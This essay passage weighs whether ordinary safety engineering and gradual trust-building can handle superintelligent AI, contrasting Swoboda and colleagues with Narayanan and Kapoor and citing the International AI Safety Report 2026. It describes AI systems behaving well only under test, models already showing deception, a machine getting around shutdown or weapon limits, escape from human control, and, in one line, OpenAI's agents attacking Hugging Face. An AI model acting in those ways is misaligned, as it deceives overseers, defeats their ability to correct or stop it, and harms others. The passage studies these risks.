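Ordinary safety engineering often improves through failure. After the Flash Crash, for example, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Swoboda and colleagues object that if superintelligent AI threatens human survival, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips, for example, would never be given more responsibility.

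This works for faults that appear early. Knight's old function in the router did no harm until the new code triggered it, so a record of good behaviour would not have revealed the danger. A system that behaved well only during tests would be even harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and expect AI to get better at detecting it too.

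Another reply is that people will have several chances to step in. Pinker's answer to the idea of a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that decisions made before anyone builds a superintelligent machine could prevent a disaster. They have less faith in later measures, such as denying the machine weapons or switching it off, because a machine that surpassed people at planning and persuasion could find ways around them. Dependence would be another obstacle, since hospital staff might know how to turn their AI off but be unable to treat patients without it.

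Resilience can also conflict with limiting access. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, partly so that defenders can use it and partly so that a few companies don't control it. They concede that wide availability could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because its secrecy and rivalries need separate study, so their argument is little reassurance about war.

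The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that familiar methods will be enough. It found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, but were improving at some of them, and that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was. It also said it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. The report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

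According to *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, if AI turns out very badly, the most likely cause will be a combination of smaller troubles. In its example, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack that falls short of a catastrophe. The American government panics and keeps the best models for itself, China starts a secret programme, and one side eventually strikes first. The essay compares this to the First World War, a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended. Ordinary safety rules usually cover one industry at a time, so they would do more to prevent another Knight Capital than to interrupt a chain of events like this.
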